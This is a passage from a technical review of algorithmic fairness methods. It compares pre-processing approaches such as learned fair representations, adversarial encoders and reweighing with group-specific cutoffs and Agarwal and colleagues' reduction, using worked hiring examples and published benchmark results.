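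| Loss | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| L_z | Σ over k of the absolute gap between the groups' average memberships in k | Information about the group |
| L_x | Σ over people of (x − x̂)², where x̂ is the membership-weighted average of the prototypes | Loss of other information about the person |
| L_y | Σ over people of −y log ŷ − (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ) | Inaccurate predictions |

The distance measure can give a feature different weights in different groups. Zemel and colleagues imagine one community where economics grades predict success at university and another where sporting achievement does. On the Adult dataset, "never married" had the largest difference in weight between women and men. Because the weights depend on the group, computing a person's Z requires knowing their group.

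Zemel and colleagues tested LFR on German Credit with age as the group attribute, on Adult with sex, and on the Heritage Health data. The Health data cover 147,473 patients, grouped by whether they were over 65, and the task was to predict whether a patient would spend any days in hospital that year. They compared LFR with ordinary logistic regression, logistic regression with a fairness penalty, and massaging combined with naive Bayes. LFR reached very low disparity on all three datasets and stayed fairly accurate. Massaging did well on Adult but much worse on the larger Health dataset. LFR was also the most consistent at giving similar predictions to people with similar features. It has performed less well in later benchmarks.

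They then tested whether a vendor could use the same representation for another purpose. They removed age from the Adult features, trained LFR to predict income with sex as the group attribute, and trained a new linear model to predict age from the resulting memberships. Its accuracy was less than 7 per cent below that of a linear model trained on the original features, and its gap between men and women was more than 97 per cent smaller.

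The result is impressive, but it comes from a single task and from the type of model that suits LFR best. When the groups' average memberships match, any weighted sum of memberships also has the same average in both groups. Acceptance rates can still differ once a vendor applies a cutoff to that sum. Suppose everyone in group a belongs half to one prototype and half to another, while half of group b belong entirely to the first and half entirely to the second. The average memberships match, so L_z is zero. But if the prototypes' scores are 1 and 0 and the vendor accepts everyone above 0.6, it accepts half of group b and nobody from group a.

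The trusted party could restore the full guarantee by drawing one prototype at random for each person, using their memberships as the probabilities, and releasing only that prototype. Two identical applicants might then receive different decisions. In the transfer test, Zemel and colleagues gave the new model the memberships rather than a randomly drawn prototype.

### Training against an adversary

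Matching averages is a weak test of whether Z reveals the group. A stronger one is to train a second model, called an adversary, to guess A from Z. Edwards and Storkey proposed learning fair representations this way in 2016, and Madras and colleagues developed the idea for data owners who don't know what their buyers will predict. Their system has four neural networks:

- The encoder turns a person's features into Z.
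- The classifier predicts Y from Z.
- The decoder reconstructs the original features from Z and A.
- The adversary guesses A from Z.

Training is a game with alternating moves. The encoder, classifier and decoder adjust to minimise

α × classification error + β × reconstruction error + γ × adversary's success

and then the adversary adjusts to increase its success against the new encoder. The weights α, β and γ set the balance between accuracy, preserving information and fairness.

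For demographic parity, the adversary's success is the share of group a it identifies correctly, plus the share of group b it identifies correctly, minus 1. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect identification scores 1. Madras and colleagues prove that no classifier built on Z can have a demographic parity gap larger than the best possible adversary's success. Suppose a vendor's classifier using Z accepts 50 per cent of group a and 30 per cent of group b. It can serve as an adversary if each acceptance is treated as a guess of "group a" and each rejection as a guess of "group b". Those guesses are right for 50 per cent of group a and 70 per cent of group b, so their success is 0.5 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.2, which equals the gap. The best adversary does at least as well, so if it scores only 0.05, no vendor using Z can, even deliberately, produce a gap of more than 5 points.

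The same argument extends the guarantee from demographic parity to equalized odds if the adversary also receives Y and has to distinguish the groups among people with the same label. The guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, however. A trained network may fall short of that, so a vendor with a better model might still recover the group from Z.

How the adversary is scored also matters. Edwards and Storkey used cross-entropy, a standard loss that averages over everyone and so gives the larger group more influence. Madras and colleagues construct an example in which group a is 95 per cent of the population and Z is either 0 or 1. Z equals 1 for about 3 per cent of group a and 40 per cent of group b. Group a is still more likely whatever the value of Z, so an adversary trained with cross-entropy always guesses "group a" and detects no disparity. When adversaries are scored by group,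 the best one finds the full gap of 37 points.

In their main transfer experiment, Madras and colleagues used Heritage Health records for more than 60,000 patients, with age above or below 70 as the group attribute. They trained the encoder for equalized odds on one label, an index of the risk of dying in the next several years. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on Z to predict whether a patient had made an insurance claim for each of ten conditions. They measured disparity as the gap in false positive rates plus the gap in false negative rates.

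Madras and colleagues' method was the fairest of the five they compared on seven of the ten tasks, and only slightly less accurate than the others. For one condition, disparity fell from 0.419 with the original features to 0.199. For trauma, where disparity was already low, it barely changed, from 0.020 to 0.019. They report an average reduction of about 20 per cent, but the figures they list for the ten conditions give an average of about 40 per cent.

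One of the other methods was a neural network with a fairness penalty on its predictions of the original label. When Madras and colleagues reused its internal representation for the new tasks, the results were on average no fairer than those from a network trained without the penalty. A network can make fair predictions on one task while its internal representation still contains plenty of information about the group. This finding supports applying the adversary to Z itself, at least for a data owner who doesn't know what vendors will predict.

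Adversarial training can be unstable, and Madras and colleagues blame this for uneven results on Adult. The variational fair autoencoder, which Louizos and colleagues introduced in 2016, doesn't need an adversary. An autoencoder compresses data into a representation, Z, and then reconstructs the data from it. A variational autoencoder's encoder produces a probability distribution over possible values of Z instead of a single value. The decoder receives A separately, so Z doesn't need to contain it. An added penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the averages of many functions of Z in the two groups and grows as those averages diverge. Madras and colleagues said in 2018 that the field still lacked a careful comparison of the two approaches.

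### Where pre-processing shades into in-processing

Unlike Feldman and colleagues' repair, LFR uses the labels, since one of its three losses is prediction error. It also trains a classifier alongside the representation. Zemel and colleagues write that LFR "more closely resembles" methods that add a fairness penalty to a classifier, which is in-processing. The adversarial system is also close to in-processing. Madras and colleagues point out that if the adversary receives only the classifier's predictions and the labels, training against it amounts to adding the disparity to the classifier's objective.

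These methods still count as pre-processing because the developer freezes the encoder, discards the original classifier, and lets someone else train a new one on Z. A developer who keeps the original classifier has in effect used in-processing. In their Health experiment, Madras and colleagues got better results when they set the weight on classification error to zero, although their adversary still used the original label.

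Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, argue that pre-processing should move further in this direction. They object that making all the features independent of A, which they call data fairness, removes more information than a single prediction task requires. Their argument uses the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation, ρ, which is the highest correlation that any function of one variable can have with any function of another. It is zero only if the two are independent. For any prediction h(X′) based on transformed features X′,

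ρ(h(X′), A) ≤ ρ(X′, A)

The prediction can't be more strongly related to the group than the features are, and its relation may be much weaker. A developer who cares about one prediction can therefore leave some group information in the features, as long as the prediction doesn't depend on it.

Their method trains a network, G, to edit the records so as to minimise

prediction error of h on the edited data + λ × ρ(h(X′), A)

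subject to limits on how far features and labels may move. Here h is an ordinary classifier fitted to the edited data with no fairness term of its own. Training alternates between refitting h and adjusting G, so the fairness penalty affects only the data. Sohn and colleagues call this "pre-processing via in-processing".

This approach gives a weaker guarantee, because group information remains in X′ and a vendor who wants to discriminate can use it. Sohn and colleagues give conditions under which a vendor who trains only for accuracy will also get a fairer model. The vendor's model must be of a type that h could have imitated, and its predictions must not jump when the features change slightly. The fairness gain for h must also outweigh several possible differences between the two models, including how far their predictions disagree. Tree-based models can violate the condition about jumps.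 In the experiments, results varied more between vendors' models when these included gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees.

Sohn and colleagues tested the method on Adult and two of the ACS tasks, employment and public health insurance, with five types of vendor model. It generally gave slightly better combinations of accuracy and demographic parity than four other pre-processing methods. Reweighing did well with gradient boosting but less well with the other models. The method that came closest, which randomly changes labels, worked well with boosting but failed with a nearest-neighbour classifier.

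They also edited photographs of faces, with sex as the group attribute. When the task was to detect smiles, G made women smile a little less and men a little more. The share of women that h classed as smiling fell from 53.1 to 51.1 per cent, while the share of men rose from 39.7 to 42.7 per cent. When the task was to detect blond hair, they passed the edited images to a smaller network trained in the ordinary way. Its equalized odds score, where zero is perfect, improved from 0.342 to about 0.11. The smaller network showed no clear improvement when it used images from an older method, which edits them to suit one fixed, already trained network.

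Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that in-processing still gave slightly better combinations of accuracy and fairness than their method, as they expected. They defend pre-processing because a data distributor can apply it without relying on its users' goodwill or skill, and because the edited data can go into older systems that nobody can modify. But G must also edit each new person's record before a vendor's model can assess it, and this requires the person's group as an input.

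## The case for acting during or after training

Sohn and colleagues use a classifier's predictions to decide how to edit the data. Supporters of in-processing and post-processing prefer to control the predictions directly, since demographic parity and equalized odds are conditions on the predictions Ŷ, not on the training data. A developer can measure the gap in the predictions and adjust until it closes, at least on the data at hand. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, object that pre-processing usually seeks one transformed dataset to suit every learning algorithm, and that the resulting classifiers are still substantially unfair in practice.

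### Separate cutoffs for each group

Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and choose a separate cutoff on its score for each group. Suppose a company has scored 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 are suitable in one group and 20 in the other. In both groups, 80 per cent of the applicants who score 80 per cent are suitable, and likewise for other scores.

| Score | Group a: suitable | Group a: unsuitable | Group b: suitable | Group b: unsuitable |
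|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 60% | 15 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 40% | 8 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 8 | 72 |

Each possible cutoff gives a true positive rate (TPR) and a false positive rate (FPR) in each group.

| Lowest score hired | Group a: TPR | Group a: FPR | Group b: TPR | Group b: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 22.5% | 20% | 1.25% |
| 60% | 85% | 47.5% | 50% | 6.25% |
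| 40% | 98.3% | 77.5% | 60% | 10% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every cutoff. If the company hires everyone who is more likely than not to be suitable, its cutoff is 60 per cent for both groups and its accuracy is 78.5 per cent. But it hires 85 per cent of the suitable applicants from group a and only 50 per cent of those from group b.

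Equal opportunity requires both groups to have the same true positive rate, so the points chosen on the two curves must be at the same height. A cutoff of 80 per cent for group a and 40 per cent for group b gives both groups a true positive rate of 60 per cent, and accuracy falls to 75.5 per cent. When scores are finely graded, a pair of fixed cutoffs can always equalise the true positive rates.

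Equalized odds is harder because both groups must be at the same point, with equal false positive rates as well. No pair of cutoffs in the table achieves this, unless the company hires everybody or nobody. Hardt and colleagues therefore use random decisions. If the company chooses at random between two cutoffs for a group, its expected rates lie on the straight line between their points. The two groups' lines cross at a true positive rate of 70 per cent and a false positive rate of 32.5 per cent. To reach that point, the company hires everyone from group a who scores 80 per cent and a random 40 per cent of those who score 60 per cent. From group b, it hires everyone who scores at least 40 per cent and a random quarter of those who score 10 per cent. Its accuracy is then 68.5 per cent.

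The most accurate solution is 70.5 per cent accurate, with a true positive rate of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 22.5 per cent. Group a gets these rates from its 80 per cent cutoff. Group b could have the same true positive rate with a false positive rate of 10 per cent, so the company would have to hire ten extra unsuitable people from group b to match the false positive rate in group a. As Hardt and colleagues put it, an equalized odds classifier must classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the hardest group.

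Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost to a lender using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the group attribute. They assumed the lender profits from applicants with at least an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting. A single cutoff for everyone earned 99.3 per cent of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8, equalized odds 80.2 and demographic parity 69.8. They see an advantage in this lost profit because, when a score predicts poorly for a small group, it gives the lender a reason to collect better data. Under ordinary training, the group's members bear the consequences instead.

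### Why a good score is enough

Hardt and colleagues also prove that waiting until after training to correct a classifier loses little accuracy if the score is good. Let R* be the ideal score, the true probability that Y = 1 given a person's features and group. Suppose a classifier satisfies equalized odds, and each applicant instead receives the decision it would give a random person with the same R* and group. Everyone with that score and group has the same chance of a positive label, so the swap changes neither the overall error nor the error rates in each group. The new procedure uses only R* and group, so no classifier that satisfies equalized odds can have a lower error than the best such classifier that uses only those two.

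Real scores are only estimates, R̂. For these, Hardt and colleagues prove that the best equalized odds classifier derived from R̂ and A satisfies

its error ≤ error of the best possible fair classifier + 2√2 × d(R̂, R*)

Within each combination of group and label, the two scores may put different shares of people above a given cutoff. The largest such difference, across all cutoffs and combinations, is d. If d is at most 1 percentage point, the corrected classifier's error rate is at most 2.8 percentage points higher than that of the best fair classifier. Both classifiers may still be poor if the features are uninformative. Hardt and colleagues advise developers to look for better features and more data before they correct anything.

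*Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) also concludes that the optimal rule is generally a separate cutoff for each group on the ideal score, possibly with randomisation at the cutoff. This doesn't mean pre-processing must do worse. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) derives a method for each of the three stages, all meant to recover the same optimal classifier. Its pre-processing method duplicates or drops records in proportions taken from the theory.

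Kamiran and Calders had already studied group cutoffs in the paper that set out massaging and reweighing. They first asked how much accuracy a perfect classifier would have to give up to reduce its demographic parity gap. If the total number of positive predictions stays the same, each point off the gap costs

2 × (group a's share of the population) × (group b's share)

points of accuracy, which is half a point when the groups are the same size. Randomly changing an imperfect classifier's decisions also gives a straight-line trade-off. Scores allow a better one, because the decision-maker can begin with the least certain cases, where a change sometimes even corrects a mistake. On Census Income, group cutoffs did considerably better than random changes with all three types of classifier they tried.

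Kamiran and Calders call these results "top-lines" that their pre-processing methods cannot beat in theory, because a classifier that doesn't use A has strictly less information. They chose not to use group cutoffs because they wanted to keep A out of decisions, and they never expected pre-processing to be more accurate.

### When correcting afterwards fails

The theorem requires a score close to the ideal one. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed cases where training discards information that a later correction needs. Suppose half of all applicants are suitable, group membership alone predicts suitability correctly 95 per cent of the time, and a test does so 90 per cent of the time. Group and test result are unrelated among suitable applicants, and also among unsuitable ones.

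A classifier trained only to make as few errors as possible will follow group membership whenever it disagrees with the test, so it accepts everyone from one group and nobody from the other. A correction that uses only this prediction and the group can't tell members of the same group apart, so it can satisfy equalized odds only by guessing, which is wrong half the time. A classifier that used the test alone would satisfy equalized odds with an error rate of only 10 per cent.

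A model that estimated probabilities would have kept the test's information. Its scores in the favoured group would be 99.4 per cent for people who passed and 67.9 per cent for people who failed. In the other group they would be 32.1 and 0.6 per cent. Cutoffs of 80 per cent for the favoured group and 20 per cent for the other would accept exactly the people who passed.

The problem therefore arises when training targets the yes-or-no decision directly, or uses the hinge loss, the standard objective for support vector machines, a type of classifier. It can also arise with squared error, which normally rewards good probability estimates, if the model is too restricted. For example, if the model could use only one feature, training would select the group and drop the test. Woodworth and colleagues propose training on half of the data with a limit on the gap, then using the other half to correct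 the gap that remains.

Cruz and Hardt tested group cutoffs at scale and found no sign of these failures in their data. They suggest that methods such as gradient boosting already produce nearly ideal scores on tabular data. They didn't test images or text.

A more common danger is that cutoffs are poorly estimated. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's cutoff tool to models in eight evaluations, including criminal justice, lending and healthcare. The tool reduced disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where the original demographic parity gap exceeded 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap was below 5. Narla had chosen the cutoffs on the same data that trained the models. The other five large-gap cases also improved when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the cutoffs on separate data. A developer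 should therefore choose cutoffs on data the model has not seen, and perhaps leave a model alone if its gap is already small.

### Adjusting the costs during training

In-processing can avoid the loss of information that Woodworth and colleagues describe, because the fairness criterion influences what the model learns. Agarwal and colleagues do this with a "reduction", which turns fair classification into a series of ordinary weighted training problems. For demographic parity, it works as follows:

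1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. Measure how often it accepts people from each group.
3. Make acceptance more costly in the group with the higher rate and less costly in the other.
4. Train again with the new costs, and repeat.

The costs in each round reflect the disparities measured in all the rounds so far. The algorithm stops when neither a different model nor different costs would change the result by more than a chosen tolerance. The final classifier picks one of the trained models at random for each decision.

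For a person in group g, the costs are

cost of rejecting = 1 if Y = 1, otherwise 0

cost of accepting = (1 if Y = 0, otherwise 0) + δ_g

The adjustment δ_g is positive for the group with the higher acceptance rate and negative for the other. With two groups, the adjustments weighted by group size add up to zero. For example, if the groups are the same size and the classifier accepts too many people from group a, the adjustments might be 0.2 for group a and −0.2 for the other group. The learner receives the lower-cost decision as the label and the difference between the two decisions' costs as the weight.

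| | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, suitable | 0.2 | 1 | Accept | 0.8 |
| Group a, unsuitable | 1.2 | 0 | Reject | 1.2 |
| Group b, suitable | −0.2 | 1 | Accept | 1.2 |
| Group b, unsuitable | 0.8 | 0 | Reject | 0.8 |

If the next classifier still favours group a, the adjustments grow. Once they exceed 1, accepting an unsuitable person from group b carries a smaller penalty than rejecting them, so the label flips, much as it does in massaging.

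The weights in the table resemble those of reweighing, but reweighing computes its weights once, from the labels, and does not adjust them if the trained classifier still accepts too many people from group a. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a simpler version of their method, which tries a grid of adjustments and keeps the best model, could arrive at reweighing's weights when set up for equalized odds. Reweighing therefore fixes one of many possible settings before training, whereas the reduction tries several and checks the predictions each one produces.

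With enough rounds, the final classifier's error is close to the lowest that its type of model can achieve under the fairness limit. The classifier meets that limit only approximately on new people, and the uncertainty depends on the number of records in each group. For most types of model, halving the uncertainty for a group takes about four times as many records. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the best model for each set of weights, which real learners may only approximate.

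Agarwal and colleagues compared the reduction with reweighing, massaging and group cutoffs on Adult, COMPAS, the Dutch census and a dataset of American law students. They used logistic regression and gradient boosting, and let every method use A as a feature. Another method often beat massaging on both error and disparity. Reweighing gave efficient tradeoffs between the two, but often left substantial disparity. Group cutoffs reduced disparity to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes made more errors than the reduction did at similar disparity. The reduction matched or beat the other methods almost everywhere. It also doesn't need A to make decisions, although the classifiers in this test had it.

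### Making one group worse off to reach equality

In the hiring example, equalising the true positive rates led the company to hire 15 fewer suitable people from group a and only two more from group b. Rejecting those 15 people closed the gap but didn't help anyone in group b. The company could have achieved the same true positive rate of 60 per cent for group b by lowering that group's cutoff to 40 per cent and leaving group a's at 60. Group a would then have kept its true positive rate of 85 per cent, and accuracy would have been 78 per cent instead of 75.5.

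Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers first flag more Black patients as high risk, accepting some false alarms, until the loss of accuracy becomes too great. If a gap remains, they can close it only by missing more cancers among white patients, which does not help Black patients.

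This happens because most methods look for the most accurate classifier that meets the equality condition. Reversing the least certain decisions changes a group's rate with the smallest loss of accuracy, and both groups have such decisions. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern on Adult when they ran Fairlearn's introductory example, which uses Agarwal and colleagues' reduction. They also found it with reweighing on German Credit, so correcting the data instead of the model doesn't obviously prevent it. The German Credit test used sex as the group attribute, although that dataset doesn't record sex reliably.

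They propose replacing equality with a minimum rate for every group, such as a true positive rate of at least 60 per cent, and enforce it with group cutoffs. On Adult, they raised women's rate of positive predictions to match men's without lowering men's, but accuracy fell more than under ordinary demographic parity. The loss of accuracy can be severe. In the hiring example, the company could raise group b's true positive rate to 85 per cent only by hiring 50 of the 80 people who scored 10 per cent, and its accuracy would fall to 58 per cent.

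Minimum rates also require room to accept more people. The company hires 85 people with a single cutoff of 60 per cent, and 90 if it lowers the cutoff only for group b. If it has only 85 jobs, each extra hire from group b means one fewer from group a. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified when it removes an entrenched advantage in access to something scarce. They see no such justification in cancer screening, where detecting one group's cancers does not require missing another's.

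*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) supports their view that the aim matters. In its model, putting more weight on the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate, but putting more weight on equality can lower the advantaged group's. Levelling down has also occurred outside research. Meta changed how it delivers adverts to comply with a legal settlement, and *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the system with real adverts. It found that differences between groups shrank, but advertisers' costs rose, so fewer people saw adverts for opportunities.

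### Decisions by coin toss

Exact equalized odds and the reduction can both require random decisions, so two identical applicants, or one person who applies twice, may get different answers. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, acknowledge this problem but show how randomness can help. In their example, scaled to eight applicants, group a has four applicants with identical features, three of them suitable. Group b has two applicants of one type, one of them suitable, and two of another type, both unsuitable.

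A fixed rule must treat all members of group a alike, so under demographic parity it must accept all eight applicants or none, and it will be wrong about half of them. If the decision-maker instead tosses a coin for each member of group a and accepts only the first type from group b, both groups have an expected acceptance rate of 50 per cent, and the expected error falls to 37.5 per cent. The gain is large because the features separate so few people, and randomising helps less when scores are finer.

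Decision-makers who object to randomness can avoid most of it. Equal opportunity needs only two fixed cutoffs when scores are finely graded. In one of Cruz and Hardt's examples, equalized odds needed no randomness once the groups' error rates could differ by 5 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues' grid version returns a single fixed model, though its accuracy may be lower or its disparity slightly higher. Software can also introduce randomness without the developer noticing. Narla got different results from identical runs of Fairlearn's cutoff tool because the tool has its own random setting, separate from the model's. Fixing that setting makes an audit repeatable, though acceptance still depends on chance.

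### Computing time and access

The reduction trains a new model in every round. Cruz and Hardt found that it took about ten times as long to fit as the gradient boosting model it started from. Changing the criterion or the permitted gap means starting again. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) raises the same objection to pre-processing and recommends group cutoffs, which need only a quick search once the scores exist. Reweighing also takes little compute, with one count and one training run.

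The reduction needs less access than most in-processing methods because it works with any learner that accepts weights and leaves the learner's code unchanged. But it doesn't help an organisation that buys predictions from a vendor. As Narla points out, the vendor may retrain the model on its own schedule or provide only the model's outputs, leaving post-processing as the only option of the three.

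Decision-makers who can't know or use each person's group can't set a separate cutoff for each group. For them, *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) offers a method that estimates from a person's features how likely they are to belong to each group and adjusts their cutoff accordingly. This correction depends on how well the features predict the group, so it uses the proxies that pre-processing tries to remove.

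## What the head-to-head comparisons found

Group-specific cutoffs lose little accuracy when a model's scores are nearly ideal, but we can't tell from theory how good real scores are. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models to find out. Group-specific cutoffs applied to the most accurate model matched or beat every pre-processing and in-processing method they tested. Other researchers have compared more methods on more measures of fairness and found no overall winner, though reweighing did well in two of those studies. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers set up their comparisons.

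### Comparing methods on equal terms

Cruz and Hardt argue that two common errors had made group cutoffs look worse than they are. One is comparing methods that leave different gaps between the groups. Researchers usually set cutoffs for exact equality, because there is a simple algorithm for it, while most pre-processing and in-processing methods leave some gap. In the hiring example, where the company scored 100 applicants from each of two groups, exact equalized odds reduced accuracy from 78.5 to 70.5 per cent. If the company accepts a gap of 12.5 points in false positive rates, it can set cutoffs of 80 per cent for group a and 40 per cent for group b and get 75.5 per cent accuracy. A rival method with the same gap and 73 per cent accuracy would look better than the exact cutoffs, but it would be less accurate than the cutoffs that allow that gap.

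The other error is to compare methods that start from different models. A fairness method built on gradient boosting may beat cutoffs applied to a logistic regression only because gradient boosting predicts better.

To remove the first error, Cruz and Hardt worked out how to find the best cutoffs for any permitted gap, r. The decision-maker picks a false positive rate and a true positive rate for each group, from those that the group's scores make possible, so as to

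minimise Σ over g of [FPR_g × P(A = g, Y = 0) + (1 − TPR_g) × P(A = g, Y = 1)]

subject to |FPR_g − FPR_h| ≤ r and |TPR_g − TPR_h| ≤ r for every pair of groups g and h

The sum is the overall error rate. Setting r to zero gives exact equalized odds, and a large enough r removes the limit. Because the objective and the limits are linear, a standard solver usually finishes in a few seconds.

To remove the second error, they use what they call unprocessing, which is roughly the reverse of post-processing. They take a classifier that a fairness method has produced and choose new cutoffs for each group purely to maximise accuracy, with no limit on the gap. If the hiring company unprocessed its cutoffs of 80 and 40 per cent, it would return to 60 per cent for both groups and recover its original accuracy of 78.5 per cent. Unprocessing thus reveals how good the scores underneath a fair classifier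 are. Cruz and Hardt used it in this procedure on each dataset:

1. Train 1,000 models, with and without fairness methods, on 60 per cent of the data.
2. Unprocess all of them, using a separate 20 per cent of the data for validation.
3. Select the one model that is now the most accurate, ignoring fairness.
4. Find the best cutoffs for that model at each permitted gap, in steps of 1 percentage point.
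5. On the remaining 20 per cent, compare the resulting frontier with all 1,000 models as they were before unprocessing.

### Eleven thousand models

The 1,000 models came from 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, each with 50 random choices of settings. Four were ordinary training with gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. Eight paired each of these algorithms with one of two pre-processing methods, LFR and Fairlearn's correlation remover. The correlation remover subtracts from each feature whatever a linear formula can predict from the group. The other eight used in-processing, with either one of two versions of Agarwal and colleagues' reduction or FairGBM, which builds fairness constraints into gradient boosting.

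Cruz and Hardt ran the procedure on the five ACS tasks with race as the group attribute, once with four groups (White, Black, Asian and other) and once with only White and Black people. They also ran it on the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), an American health care survey, to predict who would use medical services at least ten times in a year. This gave 11 evaluation scenarios on six datasets.

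In all 11, cutoffs on the selected model matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within the 95 per cent confidence intervals. Among the other methods, the reduction and FairGBM gave the best combinations of accuracy and fairness. The two pre-processing methods did poorly on every ACS task. LFR could reach low disparity, but only with a large loss of accuracy, and none of its models came near the better methods' combination of high accuracy and low disparity. Pre-processing took far less computing time than the reduction.

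The selected model used gradient boosting on all five ACS tasks with four groups. It came from ordinary training for income and public health insurance, from training on data edited by the correlation remover for commuting time and employment, and from the reduction for changes of address. Cruz and Hardt infer that where a fairness method supplies the best starting model, it helps by producing more accurate scores. They suggest that the extra computing time some of these methods use may be one reason, and cite other work in which fairness constraints helped models handle mislabelled data. An organisation might therefore gain from editing its data first and setting cutoffs afterwards, but the experiment is evidence against relying on the edited data to close the gap.

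### How far the result reaches

Cruz and Hardt's evidence against pre-processing comes from LFR and the correlation remover. They did not test reweighing, massaging or adversarial representations. They also measured disparity by equalized odds, whereas LFR is designed for demographic parity, and a useful classifier can't satisfy both when base rates differ. Even if LFR had fully achieved demographic parity, it would still have left a gap in error rates on most of these tasks. The random search over settings could have found a compromise between the two criteria, but the comparison still favoured methods designed for equalized odds.

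Some of the 11 scenarios were also so easy that any method would look good. When the data included only White and Black people, the selected model had an equalized odds gap below 10 points on four of the five ACS tasks, and below 1 point on two of them, before anyone adjusted its cutoffs for fairness. The income task was harder, with a gap of 38 points for four groups and 16 for two. On MEPS, which had only 23,380 training records, the confidence intervals were so wide that "matched" is weak evidence of equal performance. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that scores may be further from ideal on small datasets. They also used only tabular data.

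### Reweighing against learned representations

In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that reweighing did much better than LFR. They tested 12 methods, or 17 counting different versions of the same method. The eight tasks came from Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, a Portuguese bank's marketing records and MEPS, and each considered one group attribute. They applied the methods to three standard types of model and four neural networks, and repeated each run 50 times. They used four measures of fairness and 11 of predictive performance, such as accuracy and precision.

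Reweighing significantly reduced predictive performance in 27 per cent of cases, the fewest of any method. LFR caused a large loss in 89 per cent of cases, although it improved fairness most often, in 71 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute reweighing's result to the fact that it leaves features and labels unchanged, which avoids adding noise.

To judge performance and fairness together, the researchers compared each method with a crude baseline: randomly replacing some of a model's predictions with the most common label. Replacing every prediction removes the disparity between groups but makes the classifier useless. A method has a good trade-off if it loses less performance than random replacement would for the same reduction in disparity, and is a "win-win" if it improves both performance and fairness. Reweighing achieved one of these results in 77 per cent of cases, more than any other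 method. The worst method, a version of calibrated equalized odds (a post-processing method), did so in 13 per cent.

But reweighing was the best method in only 13 per cent of cases. Fairway, which combines pre-processing with in-processing, was best in 30 per cent, and the disparate impact remover in 27 per cent. One version of reject option classification, a post-processing method that changes the least certain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, was best in 23 per cent. Reweighing is therefore dependable but seldom the best choice. The 77 per cent figure also comes from a comparison with random replacement, which is an easy baseline to beat. Kamiran and Calders had found that group cutoffs do considerably better than random changes to predictions, so a method can beat random replacement and still do worse than cutoffs.

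The best method varied a great deal between tasks. Optimized pre-processing was best in 77 per cent of cases on COMPAS with sex as the group attribute, but never on Adult or German Credit. Across all methods and tasks, both fairness and performance got worse in a quarter of runs. Choosing a method by its average rank could easily produce a worse classifier than the original.

LFR may do so badly partly because of how the software runs it. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) presents a tool, built on AIF360, that compares AIF360's four pre-processing methods. LFR also produces new labels, and on German Credit it labelled all 1,000 borrowers as good risks. On COMPAS it reduced positive labels from 2,795 to 161. A classifier trained on the relabelled German data could learn only to approve everyone, so approval rates would be equal across groups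 but the classifier would be useless for telling good risks from bad.

| Gap between groups in recorded positive labels | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 19.5 points | 13.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Reweighing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LFR | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Optimized preprocessing | 5.0 | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Disparate impact remover | 19.5 | 13.5 | 7.5 |

Oldfield and colleagues conclude from these figures that the disparate impact remover has little effect on its own, but it edits features and leaves labels alone, so a measure computed from the labels could not change. Reweighing's zeros are likewise guaranteed by the formula for the weights. Results after training are more informative, and they report one example, logistic regression on Adult with reweighed data. Most of its gaps between groups moved closer to zero across a wide range of cutoffs, and the average of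 its true positive and true negative rates stayed about the same.

### The criterion affects the cost

In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2021) compared 18 versions of 13 debiasing methods on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets. Seven versions were pre-processing, eight in-processing and three post-processing. Every method improved the measure of fairness it was designed for, but its effect on other measures was unpredictable. The researchers concluded that there was "no single winner".

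On Adult, reweighing and optimized preprocessing, which aim for demographic parity, lost much more accuracy than in-processing methods that aim for equalized odds. An ordinary logistic regression on this dataset has a large gap in positive predictions between men and women but only small gaps in true positive and false positive rates, so achieving demographic parity requires changing many more decisions. The difference in accuracy loss largely disappeared on the other two datasets, where the ordinary model's gaps were more similar. A comparison that mixes the two criteria can therefore attribute a loss of accuracy to pre-processing when it comes from aiming for demographic parity.

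Islam and colleagues judged post-processing more harshly than Cruz and Hardt did. They found it the fastest approach and the least sensitive to errors in the training data, but said it typically balances accuracy and fairness poorly. They also found that some pre-processing methods became slow when the data had many features, and that the results of pre-processing varied noticeably between the five types of classifier they tried. A regulator who cleans a dataset for others to use therefore can't count on the same benefit for every user.

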